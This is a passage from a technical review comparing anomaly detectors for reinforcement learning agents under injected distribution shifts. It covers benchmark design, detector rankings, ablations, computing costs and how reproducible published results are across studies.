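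The group trained all agents by a fixed recipe and kept every one, however well it played. For each agent, they recorded new clean episodes and refitted every detector. They used 30 episodes for fitting, 20 for measuring how scores normally change over an episode, 20 for setting alarm thresholds and 20 for the final comparison. Each policy replicate is therefore a complete repetition of the experiment, so the confidence intervals include the effect of retraining the agent, unlike the July intervals. They still apply only to these six environments.

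Before running any detector, the group also committed to comparing ACTI with PEDM, with a version of ACTI that ignores actions, and with a version of ACTI that has only a forward model.

### Severities chosen before any detector ran

Researchers who set shift severities after seeing detector scores can drift towards levels that favour their own method. Mittag and colleagues prevented this by choosing severities from the environments alone. For each of the 54 combinations of nine shifts and six environments, they ran one pilot agent at many severities and measured how much the shift altered the data. The measure was the distance between the shifted states and those of the clean twin for some shifts, and could be the difference between commanded and executed actions for a stuck actuator.

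They then fitted a curve that never falls as the setting rises, and picked five levels at roughly 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of the largest effect the shift could produce in that environment. Nasvytis and colleagues had already set their noise levels by lost reward, which doesn't depend on a detector either. The November study also used the measurements to exclude combinations.

Fifteen combinations failed. In some, a higher setting had a clearly smaller effect. Others offered fewer than five distinct levels or made the simulator numerically unstable. Action-dependent dynamics also failed where its triggering condition came up too rarely or too often. The other 39 combinations qualified:

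| Shift | Environments where it qualified |
|---|---|
| Noise, dropout, regime switch, stuck actuator | All six |
| Correlation break | All except Acrobot |
| Dynamics scaling, gradual drift | LunarLander, Acrobot, Breakout |
| Delayed observations | LunarLander, Breakout |
| Action-dependent dynamics | Acrobot, Breakout |

Only the four shifts in the first row count towards the main ranking, which therefore covers 24 combinations of shift and environment. The group originally required six shared shifts but lowered the minimum to four when six proved impossible. They made this change before testing any detector, so the scores can't have influenced it.

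The main ranking covers a narrow set of shifts. Three of the four edit recorded observations, and the stuck actuator is the only live fault. None of the four changes the environment's dynamics. The ranking also leaves out all four shifts on which PEDM came first in July. For the three simulated robots, the extra combinations don't include a change of dynamics either, because correlation break was the only additional shift that qualified there. The study therefore can't show which detector would flag an increase in a walking robot's weight.

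### How ACTI works

ACTI stands for action-conditioned transition irreversibility. The detector borrows an idea from fluctuation theorems in physics, which compare the probability of a process with that of the same process running backwards. Its inventors don't claim that the score measures a physical quantity.

It uses two small neural networks. The forward model receives the state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$ and predicts the change to the next state, $\Delta s_t = s_{t+1} - s_t$. The backward model receives $s_{t+1}$ and the same action, and predicts the step back, $-\Delta s_t$. ACTI assumes that each model's errors follow a bell-shaped distribution and estimates their covariance from clean data. An error then converts into a probability density, $q_f$ for the forward model and $q_r$ for the backward one, and the detector takes the difference of their logarithms:

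$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t).$$

The subtraction is meant to stop harmless but unpredictable moments from raising the score. If such a moment is equally hard to predict in both directions, the difficulty should cancel out.

ACTI next corrects for what is normal at that point in the episode. From separate clean episodes it has the mean $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ of the difference at each timestep, and it computes

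$$z_t = \frac{|i_t-\mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}.$$

This removes score drift from the detector itself. The bars make a difference far below normal count as much as one far above it. The final score is the average of the latest 20 values, or of all values so far if there are fewer:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=0}^{19} z_{t-j}.$$

For example, suppose the state has one coordinate and both models' clean errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. At one timestep, the forward prediction is off by 0.3 and the backward prediction by 0.1. Apart from a shared constant, the log densities are −4.5 and −0.5, so their difference, $i_t$, is −4.0. If the clean mean of $i_t$ at this timestep is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, then $z_t$ is 4.0. If the previous 19 values average 0.7, the score rises only to 0.87. It would reach 4.0 if the deviation lasted 20 timesteps.

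However, if both predictions had been off by 0.3, $i_t$ would be zero and the transition would look normal. The subtraction cancels out harmless difficulty, but it can also hide a fault that worsens both predictions equally.

### The ranking on the four shared shifts

These averages weight the six environments equally and use matched times. The intervals are at the 95 per cent level.

| Detector | AUROC | Interval | False-positive rate at 95 per cent recall |
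|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 0.953–0.963 | 0.128 |
| ACTI plus state-action distance | 0.957 | 0.951–0.962 | 0.130 |
| ACTI without actions | 0.949 | 0.944–0.953 | 0.150 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 0.914–0.921 | 0.220 |
| Single-model prediction error | 0.911 | 0.908–0.915 | 0.240 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 0.900–0.910 | 0.206 |
| DEXTER+C | 0.900 | 0.895–0.906 | 0.285 |
| Time-series features | 0.898 | 0.895–0.902 | 0.221 |
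| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 0.860–0.869 | 0.345 |
| State-action distance | 0.862 | 0.847–0.874 | 0.350 |
| Autoencoder | 0.861 | 0.857–0.865 | 0.329 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.821–0.833 | 0.385 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.740 | 0.733–0.749 | 0.505 |
| Kernel density | 0.715 | 0.705–0.725 | 0.608 |
| Lyapunov | 0.630 | 0.619–0.642 | 0.829 |

State-action distance is a Mahalanobis distance computed on the state and action together. The group added it to ACTI to detect when agents are in unfamiliar conditions but each step is still predictable. The combination does no better than ACTI alone.

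ACTI leads PEDM by 0.041, with an interval from 0.037 to 0.044, so retraining the agents would be unlikely to reverse their order. Knowing the action adds only 0.010 to ACTI's score. Mittag and colleagues note that their agents nearly always take the same action in the same state, so the state already reveals most of what the action would. The exception is LunarLander with delayed observations, where ACTI scores about 0.68 and the version without actions scores 0.517.

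From fourth to eighth place, the order says less than it seems to. PEDM has a higher AUROC than DEXTER but also a higher false-positive rate, and on the latter measure it is level with the time-series features. The order also changes from one environment to the next:

| Environment | ACTI | PEDM | Single model | Time-series features | Mahalanobis | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 0.934 | 0.885 | 0.888 | 0.913 | 0.753 | 0.816 |
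| Acrobot | 0.951 | 0.904 | 0.905 | 0.698 | 0.645 | 0.696 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.986 | 0.969 | 0.951 | 0.962 | 0.890 | 0.769 |
| Ant | 0.982 | 0.961 | 0.947 | 0.964 | 0.916 | 0.652 |
| Humanoid | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.974 | 0.959 | 0.666 |
| Breakout | 0.909 | 0.805 | 0.821 | 0.879 | 0.797 | 0.693 |

The time-series features clearly beat PEDM in LunarLander and Breakout and are within 0.007 of it on the three robots, but they drop to 0.698 in Acrobot, a two-link pendulum. Without Acrobot, they would average 0.938 and PEDM 0.920, so PEDM ranks higher only because of that environment. Mahalanobis distance and kernel density also do badly there. The pendulum swings freely through most angles and many speeds in clean episodes, so perhaps few readings look rare, whereas a dynamics model can still detect readings that don't follow from the previous ones.

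Kernel density estimation ranks fourteenth here, down from third in July. It beats Mahalanobis distance in LunarLander and Acrobot, where the agent observes eight and six numbers, but does much worse than it in the robot environments, as expected from its known trouble with many coordinates. On Humanoid, Mahalanobis distance uses only a mean and a covariance matrix and reaches 0.959, as good as a trained dynamics model.

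Mittag and colleagues found PEDM ahead of the time-series features in July, and the new data also help to settle whether that result depended on their choice of agents. Over all eight shifts that qualified in LunarLander, PEDM averages 0.84 and the time-series features 0.81, so the July order holds with ten agents. The order reverses on the four shared shifts because they exclude the shifts on which PEDM does better.

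### One model does nearly as well as PEDM

PEDM's advantage over a single dynamics model is only 0.006, and their intervals overlap slightly. PEDM is ahead by 0.014 to 0.023 on the three robots and behind in the other three environments, and it uses about 17 times as many parameters. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) reports a similar result for a robot-pushing task, where plain prediction error had an AUROC of 0.982 and a version rescaled by spread had 0.972. The parallel is loose, though, because the monitors in that paper check proposed movements before the robot carries them out.

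The shared shifts probably understate what the ensemble is worth, because they contain no change of dynamics, the kind of fault PEDM was designed to find. The extra combinations do:

| Shift | PEDM | Single model | Time-series features | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, dynamics scaling | 0.790 | 0.686 | 0.723 | 0.737 |
| LunarLander, gradual drift | 0.729 | 0.633 | 0.657 | 0.679 |
| Acrobot, dynamics scaling | 0.948 | 0.868 | 0.621 | 0.766 |
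| Acrobot, gradual drift | 0.894 | 0.798 | 0.584 | 0.707 |
| Breakout, dynamics scaling | 0.727 | 0.833 | 0.917 | 0.874 |
| Breakout, gradual drift | 0.667 | 0.759 | 0.847 | 0.801 |

In LunarLander and Acrobot, PEDM beats the single model by 0.08 to 0.10, a real benefit. In Breakout it comes last of the four. The experimenters could simulate changed dynamics there only by feeding altered observations back to the agent, so these faults may resemble corrupted readings more than changed physics. This would favor a detector that looks for unusual patterns over time.

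PEDM is the best of all fifteen detectors in only two of the fifteen extra combinations, gradual drift and delayed observations, both in LunarLander. ACTI or one of its variants leads in ten. The time-series features lead in the two Breakout rows above, and DEXTER+C leads on delayed observations in Breakout with 0.720. In some combinations even the best score is low, such as 0.645 on action-dependent dynamics in Acrobot.

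The single model's result also helps to explain why ensemble disagreement trails PEDM, which the July test couldn't fully settle. The parameter counts imply that the disagreement detector consists of five networks, each exactly the size of the single model. It reaches 0.864 by measuring how much the five networks differ, while the single model reaches 0.911 by comparing its prediction with the outcome. That comparison therefore seems to help more than having four additional models.

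### The gap is widest for the weakest shifts

At the lowest of the five severity levels, ACTI averages 0.923, PEDM 0.827, the single model 0.809 and DEXTER 0.780. The gap between ACTI and the other three shrinks to about 0.01 to 0.02 at the higher levels, where DEXTER reaches 0.962. Almost half of ACTI's average lead over PEDM comes from the lowest level. Anyone who only needs to detect large faults has little reason to prefer ACTI on accuracy.

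The lowest level has about a fifth of the largest effect the benchmark can produce, which differs between shifts, so it is not necessarily subtle. For sensor noise, the effect should grow in proportion to the setting, so the lowest level would be a random error about a fifth as large as the reading's normal variation. The group chose the levels using a single pilot agent, so the effects on other agents may have been somewhat different.

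It is also unclear how much harm the weak shifts would do. The experimenters measured severity by changes in the data, not by lost reward, and three of the four shared shifts edit recordings of episodes that had already ended normally. On a real machine, a detector very sensitive to such changes could give an early warning or interrupt an agent that was coping well.

### The backward model added nothing

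The third planned comparison tested whether ACTI ranked first because it compares forward and backward predictions. ACTI-Forward drops the backward model and scores each transition by $-\log q_f$, its surprisal under the forward model. It keeps the same network design, the correction for each timestep and the average over 20 steps.

| Measure | ACTI minus ACTI-Forward | Interval | Better version |
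|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | −0.002 | −0.004 to 0.001 | No significant difference |
| AUPRC | −0.004 | −0.005 to −0.002 | ACTI-Forward |
| False-positive rate at 95 per cent recall | 0.006 | 0.000 to 0.011 | No significant difference |
| Detection delay, in timesteps | 2.2 | 1.4 to 3.2 | ACTI-Forward |

One of ACTI's two models alone performs at least as well as the full detector. A version with only the backward model also matches ACTI, with an AUROC difference of −0.001. The two models apparently carry much the same information. Any benefit from subtracting one from the other would have to be tiny, though these results don't prove that the versions are identical.

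Mittag and colleagues offer two explanations. The correction for each timestep may already remove the difficulty that the subtraction was meant to cancel. The two models' errors may also be correlated, because both models learn from the same transitions and action labels.

An experiment in Breakout suggests a further reason. The signed difference $i_t$ gives an AUROC of 0.491 and the reversed sign gives 0.548, both close to guessing, while its absolute distance from normal gives 0.922. The shifts evidently raise the difference about as often as they lower it. That would happen if they made both models' errors larger and more erratic, and the size of the forward error would then be enough to detect the shifts.

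ACTI-Forward is a single dynamics model with the same number of parameters as the single-model detector in fifth place, but its AUROC is about 0.960, compared with 0.911. The difference must come from how it processes the prediction error, mainly the averaging and the correction for each timestep. PEDM scores each transition without either step. ACTI's win over PEDM is therefore good evidence that processing the scores helps, but poor evidence that ACTI uses a better kind of model. Mittag and colleagues recommend ACTI-Forward over the detector they set out to test.

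They deserve credit for running a control that undercut their own idea, but they designed both the benchmark and the winning detector. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) shows why that matters. It surveyed tools for cleaning genetic data and found that new tools beat older ones in 94.7 per cent of comparisons in the papers that introduced them, but in 64.3 per cent of later comparisons by neutral researchers.

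Such a gap can arise without deliberate cheating. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) paired up methods and tested each one on the study design its competitor's inventors had used. Three of the four methods did worse, mainly because the data sets were different. Choosing severities blind and fixing comparisons in advance protects the November study against some bias, but not against this problem, because the shifts still come from the group's own list and the group set up the rival detectors itself.

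### What the detectors cost to run

The group timed fitting and scoring in each environment. These are the medians:

| Detector | Fitting, in seconds | Scoring one transition, in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| Single-model prediction error | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| ACTI | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 17.5 | 2.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.7 | 14 |
| Kernel density | 0.8 | 38 |
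| PEDM | 44 | 222 |
| DEXTER | 980 | 18,439 |

PEDM takes 127 times as long as ACTI to score a transition, but the difference often won't matter. A controller that acts 50 times a second has 20,000 microseconds for each decision, and PEDM would use about 1 per cent of that. DEXTER would use nearly all of it, though its time depends heavily on the number of coordinates. It takes about 4,400 microseconds in LunarLander and 117,000 in Breakout, where it would be too slow for such a controller.

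These times, except DEXTER's, come from scoring recorded episodes and dividing the total time by the number of transitions. A detector on a working robot has to score transitions one at a time, which is usually less efficient for neural networks, so the times could be longer in practice. The study did not include DEEDEE, which Aljaafari and colleagues built as an alternative to DEXTER that needs less computation.

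Fast scoring doesn't guarantee an early alarm either. With thresholds that let about 5 per cent of clean timesteps raise an alarm, the average detection delay is 11.1 timesteps for ACTI, 11.8 for the single model, 12.5 for PEDM, 38.9 for the time-series features and 46.4 for DEXTER. The difference between ACTI and PEDM is not significant. Independent random alarms at that rate would take about 19 timesteps, but that figure is not a fair benchmark for the time-series features and DEXTER. Both use overlapping windows, so their false alarms probably come in clusters with long gaps between them. On these four shifts, the dynamics models still raise the alarm much sooner than the window detectors do.

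## Separate evidence on embedding distances and exploration bonuses

Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors in July 2026 and fifteen in a November study, but neither set includes an embedding distance or an exploration bonus. Both studies use Mahalanobis distance, computed on raw states or, for Breakout, on a fixed random projection of the image, rather than on a learned embedding.

Random network distillation would be easy to add to the July framework because it needs only the recorded states. An embedding distance would take slightly more work, because the recordings contain states, actions and rewards but not the outputs of the policy network's inner layers. The detector would have to load the frozen policy and run it again on the recorded states. The version that sorts clean data by action would work in LunarLander, Acrobot and Breakout but not on the three simulated robots, whose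 actions are continuous.

Other studies have tested the two families on different tasks and mostly against different methods, so their scores can't be added to the 2026 rankings.

### Distances in a policy's embedding

Zhang and colleagues trained agents on six Atari games and measured distances in the last layer before the policy network's output. They altered the screen images in three ways: adding random noise, adding adversarial noise (a faint pattern computed from the policy network to push the agent towards its least likely action), and replacing the image with one from a different game.

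Half of the test images were altered, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent. All five detectors measured distance in the same layer, but they made different use of the covariance of the clean data. These are average accuracies, in per cent, over two tests per game in each column:

| Distance | Random noise | Adversarial noise | Another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Euclidean | 50.2 | 71.1 | 51.5 |
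| Euclidean, each feature rescaled | 52.5 | 93.2 | 54.9 |
| Mahalanobis, one covariance for all actions | 54.9 | 93.8 | 56.8 |
| Mahalanobis, one covariance per action | 57.3 | 95.4 | 59.3 |
| Robust Mahalanobis, one covariance per action | 87.1 | 95.3 | 86.4 |

Adversarial noise is easy to detect here because the network computes its action probabilities directly from this layer, so an attack can't change them without moving the embedding. Random noise that doesn't affect the choice of action may barely move the embedding. In Breakout, the Mahalanobis detector with one covariance per action reached 88.3 per cent on adversarial noise of size 0.001, but only 51.6 per cent on random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02.

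More surprisingly, this detector could not distinguish Space Invaders from Breakout, scoring 50.3 per cent. Perhaps a network trained on one game responds so weakly to another game's graphics that the embedding stays near the middle of the clean data.

#### How much the covariance estimate matters

The robust version uses only the most tightly packed fitting data to protect against contamination. The fitting data for this table contained no altered images, so the robust version's lead of about 30 points on random noise must have another cause.

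The alarm threshold is probably part of the cause. Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold, and Zhang and colleagues set theirs with a chi-squared formula that should produce false alarms on about 5 per cent of clean images. In Enduro, a driving game, the ordinary version reached 99.4 per cent accuracy on adversarial noise, so it can have raised false alarms on at most 1.2 per cent of clean images. The robust version scored exactly 95.9 per cent in five of the six Enduro tests, which suggests that it caught every altered image in those tests and raised false alarms on 8.2 per cent of the clean ones.

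The two versions therefore had very different false-alarm rates. A smaller covariance estimate makes every distance larger, so more images exceed a fixed threshold even if the order of the scores hardly changes.

Plots of the distances give this explanation some support. The paper reports that the robust estimate separated clean and altered images better in Breakout but helped negligibly in Asterix. In the accuracy table, however, it raised Asterix's score on the milder random noise from 50.3 to 84.9 per cent. The plots used a two-dimensional version of the embedding, so they can't establish whether the explanation is right, but AUROC values for the robust and non-robust estimates would.

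The next experiments added altered images to the fitting data, which the robust estimate was designed to tolerate. When 10 per cent of the fitting images were adversarial, the robust version still averaged 94.4 per cent on adversarial noise, while the ordinary version averaged 75.9 per cent.

Images from other games had the opposite effect. The robust version averaged 87.5 per cent with clean fitting data, 71.2 when 1 per cent of the fitting images came from the other game, and 55.0 when 10 per cent did. In Breakout it fell to about 43 per cent, below chance, meaning it flagged clean images more often than foreign ones.

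The grouping by action could explain this. A policy may respond to nearly every foreign image with the same action, perhaps one it seldom chooses in normal play. Foreign images could then make up most of that action's group even though they are only 1 per cent of the data set. The group's tightest subset would consist of foreign images, so a new foreign image would be close to that subset's mean and get a low score. Zhang and colleagues don't report the groups' composition, so this is a guess.

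#### Layers, dimensions and repeatability

Zhang and colleagues tested only one layer, so their results can't show whether an earlier layer retains more of the noise that the policy ignores.

They did vary how much of the layer they used. For the main tests, they compressed its 512 outputs to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Accuracy mostly rose as they kept more directions, though it fell slightly for random and adversarial noise in Breakout. Directions in which clean data hardly vary evidently help to spot anomalies, so the compression probably reduced accuracy somewhat, though it saved computing time.

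Some individual figures differ widely between the paper's two sets of results, although both sets use the same threshold setting and clean fitting data. The robust detector scores 62.0 per cent in one set and 88.5 in the other on Fishing Derby with images from Tutankham, and ordinary Mahalanobis distance scores 65.9 and 53.4 per cent on Enduro with the stronger random noise. A difference of that size between two detectors on a single test is therefore weak evidence that one is better, but the averages show the same broad pattern in both sets.

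Zhang and colleagues also ran the detectors while an agent was still learning, discarding the data they flagged. In this setting, the Mahalanobis versions no longer consistently beat rescaled Euclidean distance. The researchers suspect the covariance estimates were too noisy, because the embedding changes whenever the policy does. Better detection didn't reliably lead to higher reward.

The journal version, *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), extends the tests to classic control tasks and simulated driving. It also adds a version that sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which doesn't depend on the bell-curve assumption.

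The Atari study injected all its shifts, but none changed the game's rules or the agent's controls, and the study used no dynamics model. Its results may carry over to corrupted images, but they are not evidence about detecting a stuck motor or stronger gravity. Its accuracies are also not comparable with the AUROC values in the 2026 studies.

### Random network distillation on robot arms

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested both families on the same tasks in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* Their robot arms learned by imitating human demonstrations, not from rewards. They fitted the detectors using only successful attempts, aiming to predict when an attempt would fail.

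The study, whose method is called FAIL-Detect, compared nine anomaly scores. For random network distillation, the two networks received recent observations and the actions the robot was about to take. For the embedding distance, the group compressed visual features trained along with the policy, summarised the training data by 64 cluster centres and measured the distance from a new observation to the nearest centre. The group's own score came from a density model, a network that learns to turn familiar observations into noise with a bell-shaped distribution. An observation mapped far from the centre of that distribution gets a high score.

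Eight of the nine scores had a threshold that changed during an attempt. The group calculated these thresholds from successful attempts by conformal prediction, so a normal rise in the score towards the end of a task does not necessarily trigger an alarm. The changing thresholds serve the same purpose as ACTI's correction for each timestep.

In simulation, the robots performed four tasks, such as putting a square on a peg. Each task had a normal version and one in which the experimenters raised a camera 10 centimetres partway through. On real robots, the tasks were folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The experimenters changed the folding task either by pulling at the towel or by crumpling it beforehand and putting an unfamiliar spatula beside it. In the cleaning task, they replaced the towel with one of a new colour.

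Xu and colleagues counted how often each score ranked among the best three, using two measures of accuracy for every setting:

| Score | Simulation, top three | Simulation, first | Real robots, top three | Real robots, first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density model | 11 of 16 | 9 or 10 | 9 of 12 | 7 |
| Random network distillation | 10 of 16 | 2 | 8 of 12 | 0 |
| Embedding distance | 3 of 16 | 0 | 7 of 12 | 1 |

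The paper gives two different counts, 9 and 10, for how often the density model ranked first in simulation. The 16 cases represent only eight separate settings, each scored on two accuracy measures calculated from the same alarms.

In simulation, random network distillation clearly beat the embedding distance. The embedding distance ranked in the top three of nine scores less often than expected by chance, which would be about five of 16 cases. On the real robots, the two methods were nearly equal, but that ranking is less certain because each test had only 50 attempts, compared with 2,000 in simulation.

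The two scores also differed little in how quickly they raised alarms. Each was among the three fastest in three of the eight simulated settings.

This is useful evidence about these two detectors but weaker evidence about the families of methods they belong to. Random network distillation received the planned actions as input, but the embedding distance did not. Where a method allowed several choices of input, the group picked the one that worked best. The embedding distance was also coarse, with 64 cluster centres and no covariance matrix, so its result in simulation doesn't show how a Mahalanobis distance or a full nearest-neighbour search would have done.

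Xu and colleagues left ensembles out because of the computation they require and because random network distillation had outperformed them in earlier work. They assumed that ranking and didn't test it, and they report no results for PEDM or any other dynamics model.

#### A failure is a different target from a shift

The labels are the main obstacle to applying these results to benchmarks with injected shifts. An attempt counted as positive if the robot failed and as negative if it succeeded, whether or not the experimenters had changed anything. If the camera moved and the robot still put the square on the peg, an alarm counted as false, whereas an injected-shift benchmark would count it as correct.

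This affected the results on the real robots. With thresholds set from normal attempts only, most scores performed worse after the experimenters changed the starting conditions, and some flagged nearly every attempt, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues treat this as excessive caution, but under the rules of the 2026 benchmarks, the same flags could count as correct detections of an unfamiliar towel.

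They also tried calculating thresholds from successful attempts under the changed conditions. This reduces false alarms, but it requires data from a shift that is supposed to be new to the detector.

Even for predicting failure, no score was highly accurate. The best score in each setting, chosen after the results were known, averaged about 76 per cent balanced accuracy in simulation and 74 per cent on the robots. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The group noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the camera images.

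*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* combines random network distillation with a second indicator of failure, partly because recent robot policies can often handle brief or mild departures from their training data. An exploration bonus such as random network distillation responds to unfamiliar inputs, many of which do not cause failure.

### Surprise in a world model's embedding

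Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, used injected shifts and included an ensemble of predictive models as a competing method. Their agents learn with a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next, and practise on its predictions. The model, DreamerV2, represents each screen image by a compact encoding $z$.

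The model produces one probability distribution for $z$ from the history $h$ alone, and another after it also receives the current image $x$. The difference between them, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, is the model's surprise. It is small when the image matches the prediction. The detector raises an alarm when

$$D\big(p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h)\big) > D\big(p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0)\big) - D\big(p(z|h,x)\,\|\,p(z|h_0,x)\big),$$

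where $h_0$ is an empty history. The right-hand side measures how much closer the model gets to its full encoding with the image alone than with no information at all.

Suppose the surprise is 2, the divergence with no information is 30 and the divergence with the image alone is 5. The limit is the difference between the two divergences, 25, so there is no alarm. After a shift, the model may encode the scene poorly from the image alone, and the three values may become 18, 30 and 20. The limit then falls to 10, and the surprise of 18 exceeds it and raises an alarm. Nobody has to choose a threshold, because the limit is calculated from the divergences.

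This score is a prediction error, like those of the dynamics models, but it compares encodings inside a network instead of observed states. It also resembles exploration methods, which reward agents for surprise. It is not random network distillation, which was not among the methods compared with it.

One rival was the recurrent quantile network of Danesh and Fern, run as an ensemble of five. The other used the same world model but decoded the two encodings into images and averaged the differences between their pixels. The experimenters injected 41 changes, such as invisible cars in the game Freeway, a missing door in a gridworld, and altered friction for a simulated humanoid. These are average AUROC values, with scores reported only as "at least 0.99" counted as 0.99:

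| Injected changes | World-model surprise | Decoded images | Recurrent quantile ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games (12) | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Gridworld (5) | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Control tasks, noise (8) | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Control tasks, perturbations (8) | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Control tasks, damping or friction (8) | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.55 |

The comparison with decoded images is the most informative because both scores come from the same model. Over all 41 changes, surprise in the encoding averages 0.88 and the pixel comparison averages 0.73. For agents that observe images, this is fairly good evidence that differences inside a learned representation are more useful than differences between pixels. There are exceptions, such as low friction in the humanoid task, where the pixel comparison scored 0.85 and surprise scored 0.75.

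The win over the quantile ensemble is harder to interpret. Danesh and Fern tested the ensemble, which predicts each reading separately, on short lists of readings such as joint angles. Zollicoffer and colleagues used images even for the control tasks, where most researchers use positions and velocities. In four of the twelve Atari tests, the ensemble scored 0.40 or less, so its anomaly scores usually went down when the game changed. That looks more like a poor match between detector and data than a general weakness of dynamics models.

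The ensemble still ranked first at detecting noise in the control tasks, and its lead was largest for mild noise (0.91 against 0.76). It did badly when damping or friction changed. Danesh and Fern had found the same contrast between sensor faults and changes in dynamics.

Surprise produced far fewer false alarms than the ensemble. Its false-alarm rate was at most 1 per cent in every unaltered environment, while the ensemble's averaged 28 per cent on the control tasks and 31 per cent on Atari, even after the experimenters adjusted its settings. This makes the ensemble's short detection delays on the control tasks hard to trust, particularly in Cartpole, where its false-alarm rate reached 68 per cent.

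The results depend on the kind of world model. In Freeway, the detection score had an AUROC of at least 0.985 on three changes with DreamerV2. With a world model built on a transformer, the type of network used in language models, the same score's AUROC fell to between 0.68 and 0.88.

#### Unvisited places also look new

A further gridworld test disabled the goal and counted only the agent's contact with the fake goal as truly novel. But the detector often raised its first alarm when the agent saw the back of an open door. The door had not changed, but during training the agent had always approached from the left and had no reason to turn around, so the world model had been trained on hardly any examples of that view.

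Detection accuracy in this test was 0.49, and it rose to 0.91 after the group trained an agent from both sides of the map. A good policy visits only part of its environment, so the clean data cover only that part. A detector fitted on those data can't tell a changed environment from a part of the old one that the agent never explored. Random network distillation and embedding distances would probably have the same difficulty.

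The benchmarks with compact state vectors would test these methods under quite different conditions. DreamerV2 learned from all of the agent's training experience, whereas Mittag and colleagues gave their detectors 30 clean episodes. Their policies also had no world model, so someone would have to train one separately, and its accuracy with so little data is unknown.

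## What happens when other authors test the same detector

Enough papers have tested PEDM and DEXTER to show how well each detector's results carry over from one group's experiments to another's. This comparison isn't possible yet for the embedding distances and exploration bonuses, because studies have tested different versions of them on different tasks.

### PEDM on its inventors' own shifts

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* introduced altered versions of Cartpole, HalfCheetah, Pusher and Reacher. In the summary that Nasvytis and colleagues give of its results, PEDM beat the other detectors in almost all of these and tied with the recurrent quantile network on Danesh and Fern's benchmark. Nasvytis and colleagues then reran PEDM on the Cartpole and Reacher shifts. Each figure here averages five shifts:

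| Environment | PEDM, minor shifts | PEDM, severe shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Reacher | 0.64 | 0.89 |

PEDM scored at least 0.90 on all five severe Cartpole tests, which fits the original claim. Because PEDM worked on these tests when its competitors ran it, a faulty setup is unlikely to explain its poor scores on time-correlated noise in the same 2024 paper.

The Reacher results are harder to believe. PEDM has an AUROC of 0.98 for a severe outside force, yet its cumulative-sum version, PEDM+C, took an average of 200.8 timesteps to detect it. That is about the length of an episode, so PEDM+C practically never raised an alarm. The same happened with multiplied actions (0.95 and 196.6 timesteps) and offset actions (0.98 and 192.3). DEXTER+C raised its alarm sooner than PEDM+C on four of the five severe Reacher shifts, even though DEXTER had the lower AUROC on three of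 those four.

A few unusual clean episodes may have pushed PEDM+C's threshold too high. Nasvytis and colleagues may also have reported the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, since no AUROC value in the 2024 tables is below 0.5. A reported 0.98 could then be a true value of 0.02, which would mean that PEDM's scores fell after onset. In that case, a cumulative sum that responds only to increases would never reach its threshold. The raw scores would show which explanation is right.

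The rerun can't confirm PEDM's original ranking either, because it leaves out the detectors PEDM beat. It can only show whether PEDM still scores well on the shifts. In Cartpole, PEDM seems to score well on large faults but not very well on small ones.

Noise in the normal environment could change PEDM's score from one study to the next. In the master's thesis *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chobanov (2023) points out that earlier work on detecting changed dynamics had used noise-free environments with deterministic transitions. In such an environment, a good model's prediction errors can be close to zero when there is no fault, so even a small fault stands out. Nasvytis and colleagues' scenarios contain noise from the first timestep, which makes the errors large even without a fault.

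### Repeated figures that are not repeated measurements

DEEDEE's paper appears to offer a second check of PEDM and DEXTER. Aljaafari and colleagues say that they used the implementations from the 2024 paper, and they report scores for many of the same scenarios. These are the numbers of AUROC values that the two papers have in common:

| Detector | Scenarios in both papers | Same score to two decimal places |
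|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 34 | 34 |
| DEXTER | 34 | 32 |
| OCD | 24 | 24 |
| Chan's detector | 24 | 24 |

The two exceptions are DEXTER's doubtful body-mass scores in Reacher. The experiments involve random noise, random onsets and freshly trained networks, so an independent rerun would almost certainly change some of the 116 figures. Aljaafari and colleagues either copied the scores or ran the same code with the same seeds, and neither would show how much the results vary.

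For PEDM and DEXTER, this leaves Pusher as the only new evidence. When the agent's actions are multiplied by a constant, PEDM scores 0.50 in Pusher at both severities, whereas it scored 0.94 and 0.95 on the severe version in Cartpole and Reacher. PEDM could have a real weakness here. But it also scores exactly 0.80 in seven of the ten Pusher tests, and DEXTER scores exactly 0.85 in seven, so I would not put much weight on either row without the underlying scores.

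According to the paper, the procedure that generated the 45 fitting episodes also injected a shift partway through each one. This may just be loose wording, but if it is accurate, DEEDEE learned partly from the shifts it later had to detect, and its scores are not comparable with the 2024 scores printed beside them.

### DEXTER against PEDM in three groups' tests

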